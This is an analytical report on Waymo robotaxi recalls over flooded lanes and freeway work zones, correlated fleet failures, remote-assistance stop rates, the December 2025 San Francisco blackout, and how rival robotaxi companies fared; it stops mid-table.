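Waymo's robotaxis still passed stopped buses after the update. A parent may not care much that this happens less often than before, but a regulator deciding whether a repair was adequate has to ask how often human drivers do the same and whether any repair could eliminate it.

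### Flooded lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) links the recall that followed to flooding in San Antonio.

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads, a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane. The sensors had found the water, so the failure was in how the car responded. Slowing is a sensible response to most things a car can't identify, such as a plastic bag or a shallow puddle, but in deep water it only delays the car floating or stalling.

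The same day, Waymo used weather rules and changes to its stored maps to restrict where and when its cars could drive, so that they would be less likely to meet a flood on a faster road. This shrank the operating domain, the term used in its approval. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall, based on one event in which nobody was aboard.

Keeping cars away from floods doesn't change how they behave when they reach one. The restriction also depends on Waymo correctly predicting where water will collect. If the restricted area is too small, cars will encounter floods on streets that have never flooded before, and if it is too large, people will lose rides on ordinary wet evenings. NHTSA did not accept the restriction as a full repair. In a letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency marked the remedy as "not supplied" and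 required Waymo to amend its report once it had a remedy.

### Freeway work zones, April to July 2026

On April 11, five months after Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. These were planned closures, which road agencies announce in advance. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

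Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade was riding in one of them with his fiancée. He told a local television station that the car sped up to 70 miles an hour in the construction lane with police nearby, and that "no one was picking up" when they called for help (The Washington Times, 2026). The speed is Slade's estimate, but Waymo acknowledges that its cars could drive "at speed" in such zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19.

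Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognize the construction zone, or did both.

The first cause is easier to understand with invented numbers. Driving software compares several possible paths and chooses the one with the lowest total penalty. Suppose a truck is merging from the right as the lanes narrow. Staying beside the truck carries a penalty of 8 for the risk of a sideswipe, and slipping between two cones into the empty lane on the left carries a penalty of 5, so the software chooses the gap. It has recognized the cones and is designed to avoid crossing them, but it treats the closure as one more penalty to weigh against the others.

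A careful human driver would hardly consider taking the gap, because a closed lane may contain workers, an open trench or a parked road roller just out of sight. The penalty of 5 reflects only the empty lane that the car can see.

In the second cause, the car makes no trade-off, because it doesn't understand what the cones mean and treats the road ahead as clear. That would fit Slade's account of a car that accelerated. It would also explain why part of the remedy makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

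Waymo joined the two causes with "and/or" and did not say how many cars had each problem. The repair depends on the cause, because raising the penalty for crossing cones doesn't help a car that hasn't understood them. A penalty so high that a car never passes a cone could also trap it when police want traffic to cross the line.

The update addressed both causes. It improved recognition, gave work zones higher priority relative to other hazards, and improved how a car responded to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might be in a work zone. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and give remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

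Waymo started installing the update on June 16 and had it on every car by June 29. Freeway driving began to resume on June 25, but public freeway rides did not restart until July 29, according to *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026). *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (Talk 650 KSTE, 2026) lists Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles as the cities where they restarted. In the weeks between, the cars presumably drove on freeways without public riders.

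### Freeways again, October and November 2026

Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo's cars were in eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes. On November 6 the company updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The wording suggests that the update was mainly meant to make the cars encounter fewer closures. On November 9 three more cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

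California's DMV acted on two events that month. On November 5, three cars entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and on November 6, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones*).

These dates don't quite match the recall filing, which has three cars entering a closure on November 9. There may have been two groups of three cars, or Popa's dates may be a few days early. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, put both of the DMV's events in the previous week, which supports the November 9 date. If that date is right, the closure that led to the ban came three days after Waymo's latest update. Either way, the eight earlier incidents came after the June update.

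In a different kind of error, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass a highway patrol car that was running a traffic break. In a traffic break, an officer drives slowly from side to side across all the lanes, with lights flashing, to hold back traffic while crews clear debris or reach a crash. There are no signs to warn drivers. Hogan, who had never heard of the practice before moving to California, recalls slowing down and staying behind the police the first time, because the swerving patrol car was clearly not meant to be passed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

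The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only where the software detected a possible work zone. A traffic break has no cones and can happen on any stretch of freeway, so the improvement may never have applied.

Starting November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both testing and rides. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, stressed that the incidents had recurred despite earlier restrictions and corrections. By the time the order became public on November 17, Waymo had also withdrawn from freeways in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. Waymo said it wanted to review how its cars were performing.

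Two days later Waymo filed the two new recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the lane closures to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy. The other recall followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer directing traffic at an intersection, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver told to wait knows that the instruction still holds when a bus passes in front of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on November 6.

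At the end of November, Waymo still had no remedy for closed freeway lanes except staying off freeways. A spokesperson described the recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". That is partly fair, because Waymo files these reports and restricts its cars itself, sometimes within hours, judging by the flood. But the same defect had led to two recalls in about five months.

### Seven cars on one day

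On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area ended up on the wrong side of the cones at roadworks. They were running the same software, so they probably failed for the same reason, which engineers call correlated failure. Thousands of human drivers also passed roadworks there that day, and a few may have made the same mistake, but for unrelated reasons such as a phone call, a drink or a dirty windshield.

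Suppose 100 cars pass a closure and each has a 1 in 100 chance of driving into it. On average, one car will. If the errors are independent, as human drivers' errors mostly are, the chance that seven or more cars drive into it is about 1 in 14,000.

Now suppose all 100 cars run identical software that misreads one closure in every 100. The average is still one car per closure. But at 99 closures nobody goes in, and at the last one all 100 cars do. The general formula for the variance, a measure of how widely the number of errors swings around its average, is

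variance = *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of cars, *p* the chance that each makes the error, and *ρ* the correlation between any two cars, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With *n* = 100 and *p* = 0.01, the variance is about 1 for independent drivers and 99 for identical ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it to almost 11.

Errors across Waymo's fleet are partly correlated. Cars running the same code still arrive at different moments, in different lanes and in different traffic, so one may have a merging truck beside it and the next may not. Human errors are partly correlated too. A badly placed sign can mislead a whole line of drivers, and on January 12 in Austin a human driver followed the Waymo past the school bus.

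The danger to a road crew comes from several cars arriving in a row at freeway speed. Crews expect an occasional lost driver and often park a heavy truck behind the work area to stop one, but a group of cars is harder to plan for. Waymo has had this problem since before its first recall, when two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck minutes apart.

Correlated failures also make Waymo's crash record less reassuring. Researchers' uncertainty ranges for its crash rate assume that crashes happen independently. Those ranges describe ordinary collisions well enough, but a new software release could introduce a shared fault that was absent from all earlier driving, as the August 2025 release did with school buses.

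### One repair for every car

Shared software also helps, because when Waymo corrects an error, every car gets the correction at once or within a couple of weeks. By contrast, a teenager who gets a ticket for passing a school bus may never do it again, but the next teenager has to learn the same lesson.

| Defect | Cars | Time to reach them all |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded lanes (limits on driving only) | 3,791 | The same day |
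| School buses | 3,067 | 12 days |
| Freeway work zones | 3,871 | 13 days |

Waymo could probably have sent out the software updates faster, but it releases them in stages in case a fix causes new problems. In an ordinary recall, owners have to bring in their cars, and many never do.

A repair that works improves thousands of cars at once, and they stay improved, which no driver education program has achieved. If the repair fails, thousands of cars still have the same fault, and their operator may believe it is gone.

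### Why a repair may not hold

Some of these repairs failed because the same behavior had more than one cause. A car could pass a school bus because two parts of the software clashed or because of a wrong answer in Michigan. It could drive into a work zone because of a bad ranking or because it missed the zone altogether. Wilkins quotes a description of the autumn incidents as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which doesn't mention ranking. Waymo may therefore have fixed the ranking problem in June but only partly solved the recognition problem, though this is a guess from a few words.

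Roadworks also vary more than most things a car encounters. Engineers can replay the closures of April and May in simulation until the new software handles every one, but the crew on US 101 in November will have set out its cones a little differently. Software that handles thirteen known closures can still fail at a new one.

It is also difficult to tell from a quiet period that a repair has worked. Between the start of public freeway rides on November 12, 2025 and May 18, 2026, there were three days on which Waymo recorded cars entering work zones. That is about one such day every 62 days. (Counting days makes more sense here than counting cars, because cars that err together are not separate evidence.) If the June update had done nothing at all, the chance of getting through a period of *t* days without an incident would still have been

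e^(−*t*/62)

At the old incident rate, the chance of no incidents in the five weeks between the first return to freeways on June 25 and the public restart was about 58 percent, even if the fleet had been driving as much as before. For the nine weeks from the public restart to October 1, when the next incidents on Waymo's list begin, the chance was about 36 percent. An August and September without incidents would therefore have been quite likely even with no improvement. To be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen, Waymo would have needed about 187 days without an incident. That is three times the earlier average of 62 days between incidents, and as long as the whole period before the repair.

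The estimate is rough because Waymo mentions "other events" in its June filing beyond the three dates, and its freeway mileage changed from month to month. More incidents before the repair would shorten the wait. But no taxi company would willingly suspend a service for half a year to find out, and if it suspended the service completely, it would learn nothing about real closures.

Waymo can gather evidence faster by seeking out road closures. With a specialist at the wheel, a car could pass several work zones a night. Waymo can also build closures on a test track, where it already stages pedestrian emergencies. California's order stays in force until Waymo shows that its corrections work, and the DMV will have to decide how many closures, and how many kinds, are enough.

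## How often the cars need human help

Most problems a robotaxi runs into never lead to a crash or a recall. When the software can't determine what to do, it sends a question to staff in an office, and sometimes the car stops until someone replies. California requires Waymo to report these stops, which happen hundreds of times as often as collisions.

### What the remote staff can do

When a Waymo car reaches roadworks where the cones could be closing either of two lanes, its software can send a remote employee a question about which lane is closed. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses a similar example to explain remote assistance. The employee sees the camera feeds and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video before answering. In harder cases, the employee can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.

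The software stays in control of the car while it waits for a suggestion, and it checks each suggestion against its sensor readings. In one Waymo video, a car delays taking a proposed route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the process in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the practice. Each request goes to a remote worker who is free and certified for that kind of task, so staff do not watch particular cars. A task can be as simple as checking whether a passenger left the car dirty. McNamara wrote that the software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before anyone replies.

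About 70 people were on duty at any time that month, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two cities in the Philippines. The Event Response Team, a more experienced group based in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing.

The Philippine staff became news on February 4, when Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate committee about them, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance from Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). His *Written Testimony* (2026) does not mention remote assistance.

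### Why nobody steers from an office

In remote driving, a person somewhere else watches a screen and works the steering and brakes. Waymo says it has never done this, mainly because of the delay. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its American centers, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. A remote driver in the Philippines would see the street a quarter of a second late, and each command would take another quarter of a second to reach the car. At 25 miles an hour, the car would travel 5.6 meters in that half second, not counting the driver's reaction time.

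The delay in human advice is tolerable because the software checks the advice against what is on the road when it arrives. This check works best for a suggested path, which the software can reject if a cyclist is in the way. It is probably less effective at catching a wrong fact, such as the mistaken reply in the Austin school bus case that the NTSB is investigating. Nothing was in that car's way, so a check for obstacles would not have led the software to reject the reply.

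Waymo's staff cannot drive the cars remotely, so when one gets stuck, a person usually has to go to it and get in. Waymo has built one limited exception for high-speed roads. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder, a member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. By February, Waymo had used this tool only in training. Tesla's remote staff may drive its robotaxis at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

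### One stop every 206 miles

According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026 while driving 33.3 million miles and giving 4.08 million rides. That is one stop every 206 miles, or about four for every 100 rides.

A passenger's chance of experiencing such a stop is lower than 4 percent, because some stops happen in empty cars. The average ride was 4.25 miles, so if stops are spread evenly over the miles, about one ride in 48 includes a stop. Someone who takes two rides a week would experience one about twice a year.

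Waymo has roughly 2,100 cars in California, so the average car drives about 170 miles a day and stops for help on slightly more than half of all days.

It is not entirely clear what Hubbard counts as a stop. The state's taxi regulator, the CPUC, requires companies to report "stoppage events", which last at least 120 seconds and in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. If Hubbard's count follows that definition, each of the 161,824 stops lasted at least two minutes, much longer than the "matter of seconds" that McNamara gives as the average wait for advice. Both can be true if most requests for advice never become long stops. There would then be many more requests than stops, but Waymo has not published the number of requests.

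The definition could also overstate how often the cars need help. Waymo argues that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be sure the car needed the help it received. For example, a car waiting behind a truck may receive advice just as the truck pulls away.

Only some of the underlying data are public. The CPUC posts Waymo's reports on its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page with some fields redacted, because Waymo claims they are confidential. The regulator has been reviewing such claims for reports going back to 2022.

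McNamara told Markey that better software had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile over time. The rate of long stops in California, however, was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, as mileage rose 18 percent between them. Two quarters are too short to rule out a longer decline, and requests could be falling even if long stops are not.

### Finishing a trip and avoiding harm

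According to the insurance institute, driverless Waymos had about one police-reportable crash per 780,000 miles between 2021 and 2024. Stops for remote assistance are about 3,800 times as common. At these rates, a car that stops for help on about half of all days would go more than 12 years between police-reportable crashes.

| Event | Where and when | Number | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
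| Remote assistance stop | California, July to September 2026 | 161,824 | 206 |
| Collision of any kind | California, July to September 2026 | 201 | About 166,000 |
| Police-reportable crash | Four cities, July 2021 to December 2024 | 64 | About 780,000 |

The top and bottom rows describe different years, cities and software, and the bottom row leaves out freeways, so the ratio of 3,800 is only a rough guide. The two California rows are easier to compare because they cover the same cars over the same miles. In those rows, there are about 800 stops for each collision, counting even the lightest contact as a collision.

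The gap is so large because reliability can mean either that a car completes a trip without help or that it does no harm on the way. A Waymo that stops at a confusing junction and sends a question to a human is unreliable in the first sense but usually reliable in the second.

Engineers can trade fewer crashes for more delays, or the reverse, by changing how sure the software must be before it proceeds without help. Suppose a car meets 1,000 slightly odd junctions, and 999 of them are safe to cross. Stopping at all of them would prevent one crash but delay 999 trips unnecessarily, while never stopping would avoid the delays but cause the crash. Waymo can make its software cautious because a delay of a few seconds does little harm. Caution is less worthwhile when help is slow or the car stops somewhere dangerous.

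Neither figure can replace the other. A fleet could have very few crashes and still be unable to run for a day without its remote staff.

### Nearly half the miles are empty

In the third quarter, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Cars drove about 8.2 miles for each ride, nearly twice the length of the average ride. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50 percent in three months.

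Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may be positioning cars for new areas, and that the freeway pause may have left cars in the wrong places. The state's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Empty cars need help too. If they stop as often as occupied ones, about 77,500 of the quarter's stops happened with nobody inside. Empty driving also affects the number of stops per 100 rides, which rose by about a fifth between the two quarters because the cars drove farther and gave fewer rides. Stops per mile did not change, so the per-ride figure alone could wrongly suggest that the software had become worse.

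### The power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's cars can do so. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the software sometimes requested human confirmation that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had kept from the service's early days.

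Waymo (2026), in a filing with the CPUC, gives the order of events:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and the cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities are losing power |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and replies slow down |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the return of its cars |
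| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos were in the area affected by the power cut at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so press reports and a city agency were wrong to describe this as 1,500 stalled cars. At the 2026 California rate, 829 cars would make about 300 such stops in 11 hours, so there were at least five times as many as normal. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96 percent of the 1,593, the car eventually drove on by itself.

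In early January, Waymo would not give the regulator a count of the stops, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company disclosed the count three weeks later but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential.

### Help sized for a normal day

An average day is a poor guide to how many remote staff a fleet needs. In February 2026 Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, which at one stop per 206 miles is roughly 115 stops an hour across the country. If the cars got into difficulty independently of one another, that number would vary little. Only about one hour in a thousand would have more than 150 stops, and a company could cover nearly every hour with about a third more staff than the average requires.

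Long stops are not independent of one another during a power cut, or when shared software makes several cars misread the same closure. The affected part of San Francisco alone had about 145 long stops an hour, more than the whole country would have in an hour on an ordinary day at the 2026 rate.

Waiting times also rise abruptly once requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, as with any team of fixed capacity. As an invented example, suppose five people are certified to confirm dark traffic signals and each reply takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 600 requests an hour. At 300 requests an hour, nearly every car gets a reply at once. At 900, the backlog grows by 300 every hour, and after one hour a new request waits 30 minutes.

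Cars waiting for a reply then make the problem worse by blocking junctions that other cars need to cross. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing the blockage may require moving cars in a particular order, which is hard if staff handle each request separately.

Carnegie Mellon safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. The timeline supports him on staffing and the delay, since nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. But the software also contributed, because a rule that sends a question whenever the car is slightly unsure makes sense when replies take seconds but not half an hour.

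Waymo's staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic signals jump, and the company can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added.

### In the way of fire engines

The hearing was mostly about emergency crews. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported that at least three Waymos had directly hindered emergency services during the power cut. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

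When remote advice fails, Waymo sends a roadside crew or a tow truck. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the city's fire department, said that firefighters can't always reach Waymo by phone and that remote staff sometimes can't move the car. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, complained that her colleagues were becoming "default roadside assistance".

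Moving a stuck robotaxi takes a police officer away from the emergency, even when it is done quickly. On March 1, 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. An officer got into the car after about 30 seconds, took nearly another minute to switch it to manual control with Waymo's help, and drove it into a parking garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) cites Waymo's figure of under three minutes for the whole episode. A human taxi driver would probably have moved as soon as someone shouted at them to.

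Since July 1, California has required robotaxi companies to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Three days later, San Francisco had another mass stall. After the Fourth of July fireworks, more than 30 Waymos were stuck in the only parking area for the show, and others blocked streets and trapped city shuttle buses. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4000 Cars on the Road* reports that some people were stuck behind the Waymos for over three hours. Several of the cars ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026).

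The trouble that night was a crowd of more than 100,000 people going home at once, on a date that everyone knew in advance. The traffic lights were working, so marking a blackout on the map would not have helped. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) quotes a letter to the state in which Lurie, who generally supports the industry, argued that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". Waymo replied that it had served other big events successfully, including World Cup games. That shows crowds don't always cause the cars to fail, but emergency services still have to plan for the nights when they do.

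### Is the service really autonomous?

Markey's office concluded that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. It sent questions to seven companies, and all refused to say how often their staff step in. Waymo called the number a trade secret. It answers the wider charge by saying that its software does all the driving and its staff only give advice.

Arithmetic supports Waymo on the narrow point that the 70 people were not driving the cars. The cars drove four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. At an average speed of 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 cars would be moving at any moment. That is too many for 70 people to drive, especially as some of them were dealing with collisions or dirty seats.

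The remote staff were not a secret either, since Waymo had described their work in 2024. The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* argues that crashes and other incidents deserve scrutiny, but that alarm about what the staff do and where they sit doesn't help. The location matters less than Markey suggests. The extra 100 milliseconds of delay from the Philippines is small compared with the seconds a person needs to read a scene, and the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan. Markey's office has a better case on licenses. Staff in the Philippines need only a Philippine driver's license, and though Waymo trains them in American road rules, they have not had to pass an American driving test.

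Markey is right in his broader argument that the service depends on people. Without remote staff, the cars could still drive, but at California's rate more than half would get stuck within a day. Some would free themselves after a few minutes, and the rest would need a crew.

The engineering definition of Level 4 allows for this, because it requires only that the car reach a safe state without a human. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, from the same set of replies to Markey, Interiano (2026) wrote that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck's safety should not be affected, and it might pull off the freeway. Waymo says its cars can also find a place to pull over if they lose contact. That is enough on most streets, but in San Francisco in December, some cars waited in the road for answers that didn't come, at junctions where the traffic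 lights were out. A car stopped there is safe for its passenger but endangers a patient in an ambulance stuck behind it.

Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). No federal standard sets how many staff a fleet must have on duty or how quickly they must respond. Waymo has not updated its figure of 70, though its fleet has grown by about half since then.

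## Why the rollout was slow: rivals, regulators and cost

Waymo took eleven years to get from Google's first experiments to a driverless service open to the public, and another six to reach 15 cities. Unready software, the time needed to prove safety, regulators and cost all slowed it, but not equally. Rival companies and other places offer a rough test of how much each obstacle mattered, because in some cases one obstacle was small or absent. If regulators had been the main obstacle, for example, robotaxis should have appeared first in states that required no permit.

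### No rival got there first

| Company | First driverless rides for the public | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | October 2020, Phoenix | About 4,500 cars by November 2026 |
| Cruise (General Motors) | February 2022, San Francisco | Lost its California permits in October 2023; GM stopped funding it in December 2024 |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing | About 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025 |
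| Zoox (Amazon) | September 2025, Las Vegas | Paid rides from August 2026 |
| Tesla | 2026, Austin | About 1,300 robotaxis by December 2026 |
| Uber | Never | Sold its self-driving unit in 2020 |
| Argo AI (Ford and Volkswagen) | Never | Closed in 2022 |
| Apple | Never | Dropped its car project in 2024 |

These companies had different budgets, sensors and regulators, and none opened before Waymo. Cruise, the closest, opened 16 months later. Their leaders had been as optimistic as Waymo's. Cruise planned to open in San Francisco in 2019, and in April of that year Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

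So many companies missed in the same direction that they probably met the same obstacle, and the software is the obvious candidate. The eight cases are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent, because engineers moved between these companies and took their assumptions with them. Shimanuki and colleagues blame the exits on "immense technical challenges and high costs", which leaves open how much each contributed.

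### Uber in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The car was then about 110 meters away, traveling at about 44 miles an hour. The average driver in the earlier stopping-distance table would need about 58 meters to stop from that speed.

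Uber's software used up the time it had to react by repeatedly relabeling Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each new label, it discarded her earlier movements and started its prediction again. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. The NTSB named the safety driver's looking at a phone as the probable cause and also criticized Uber's weak safety culture.

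Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing, and Uber never returned to the state with a driverless service. Waymo was testing in the same metropolitan area under the same light rules, and it opened to the public there two and a half years later. Since state law was the same for both companies, the difference probably came from the quality of their software and the care they took in testing it.

### Cruise, a year ahead in San Francisco

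Cruise is the best evidence on how much time a company could save by moving faster. According to CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, Cruise applied to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco on November 5, 2021 and got permission on June 2, 2022. Waymo applied 13 months after Cruise and got permission 14 months after Cruise did. Although Cruise had started four years after Google, it had passed Waymo in the hardest city either of them served.

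On August 10, 2023, the CPUC let Waymo start charging fares and let Cruise expand. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. On October 2, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, as it would after a minor crash, dragging her about six meters.

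The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, partly because Cruise had not told regulators clearly about the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere. GM had spent more than $10 billion on the company by the time it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

A human driver caused the first impact, and few people would have blamed Cruise for the second. Cruise's failure came afterward, when a person was trapped under the car, a situation its testers had evidently not covered. Waymo's emergency tests also had gaps, so it might have met a similar situation, though its smaller fleet in those years made that less likely. Cruise had saved about a year, but it lost its whole business 16 months after it began charging for rides.

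### Tesla's forecasts and Tesla's service

Musk kept making forecasts after the million cars he had predicted for 2020 failed to appear. In 2025 he aimed to cover half the American population by the end of the year. By October he had lowered the target to eight to ten cities, with no safety drivers in parts of Austin, according to the financial site Longport.

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with an employee aboard (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The Austin fleet did not appear to be running without employees until August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla itself was not ready to take them out. Regulators can't have caused the delay, because Texas required no state permit for most of that time.

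Tesla has also counted its miles in different ways. Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) gives a quarter of a million "unsupervised" miles in Austin by October 2025, when employees were still riding along. Nine months later, the company's total was 380,000. The later figure probably leaves out miles with an employee in the passenger seat, since otherwise the cars would have added only about 130,000 miles in that time.

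Since then the mileage has risen quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Tesla's driverless miles |
|---|---|
| Late July | 380,000 |
| September 3 | Over 1 million |
| End of September | About 2 million |
| December 2 | "10 million autonomous miles" |

The September 3 figure is from James (2026), *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Tesla did not say whether the last figure includes supervised miles. Its best week by late October was 558,000 miles, so it would have had to average about a million a week from then on to reach 10 million driverless miles by December 2. That is possible if its mileage was growing by 17 percent a week.

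Musk said the race with Waymo in Austin "was never a real contest" after Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles there in one week. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that the Waymo figure used for comparison, 406,000 miles, was a weekly average from the spring. Nationally, Waymo was driving seven times as far.

Tesla went from supervised to driverless rides in about 14 months, compared with 22 months for Waymo in Phoenix. Tesla did so six years later, with much better AI methods and Waymo's example to follow. Tesla's faster progress is what one would expect if software had been the main obstacle and was getting easier to build.

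It is too early to know whether Tesla's cars are as safe as Waymo's. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) quotes the company's claim from July. At the institute's rate for human drivers in Austin, 3.48 police-reportable crashes per million miles, people would average about 1.3 crashes over 380,000 miles and have about a one in four chance of none.

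Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Waymo's driverless cars had 7.45 crashes of every kind per million miles in the institute's study. The Cybercabs would match that rate if they had driven about 1.1 million miles. Tesla's whole driverless fleet drove perhaps three times that distance in those months, but the Cybercabs' share is unknown, and companies no longer have to report every minor crash. Motorhead (2026) argues from federal reports that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have been rising faster than its miles, in a critic's newsletter titled *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. The numbers are still too small to settle the question.

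### Different rules in China

Chinese operators provide a comparison under a different legal system. City governments there issue the permits, and several have promoted robotaxis as a local industry. Baidu's cars are also much cheaper than Waymo's. The company put the price of its sixth-generation Apollo Go vehicle at about $28,000.

Baidu's growth suggests that American regulators and expensive cars did not hold Waymo back, because Baidu should otherwise have pulled far ahead. It began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, 22 months after Waymo opened to everyone in Phoenix. With different regulators, vehicle costs and streets, Baidu's Apollo Go service reached about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about six months after Waymo.

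The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide began driverless service after Baidu, and WeRide has since taken it to Abu Dhabi. Some companies left the field, including TuSimple, which worked on trucks and ran short of money. Didi stopped testing in California.

The comparison can't show whether Baidu's cars are as safe as Waymo's, because China publishes no crash-by-crash record like NHTSA's. A looser standard of proof might have helped Baidu start when it did, but Baidu still did not start before Waymo.

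### States with few rules

Several American states let driverless cars onto their roads long before Waymo brought any passengers there.

| State | Law allowing driverless cars | First public Waymo service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
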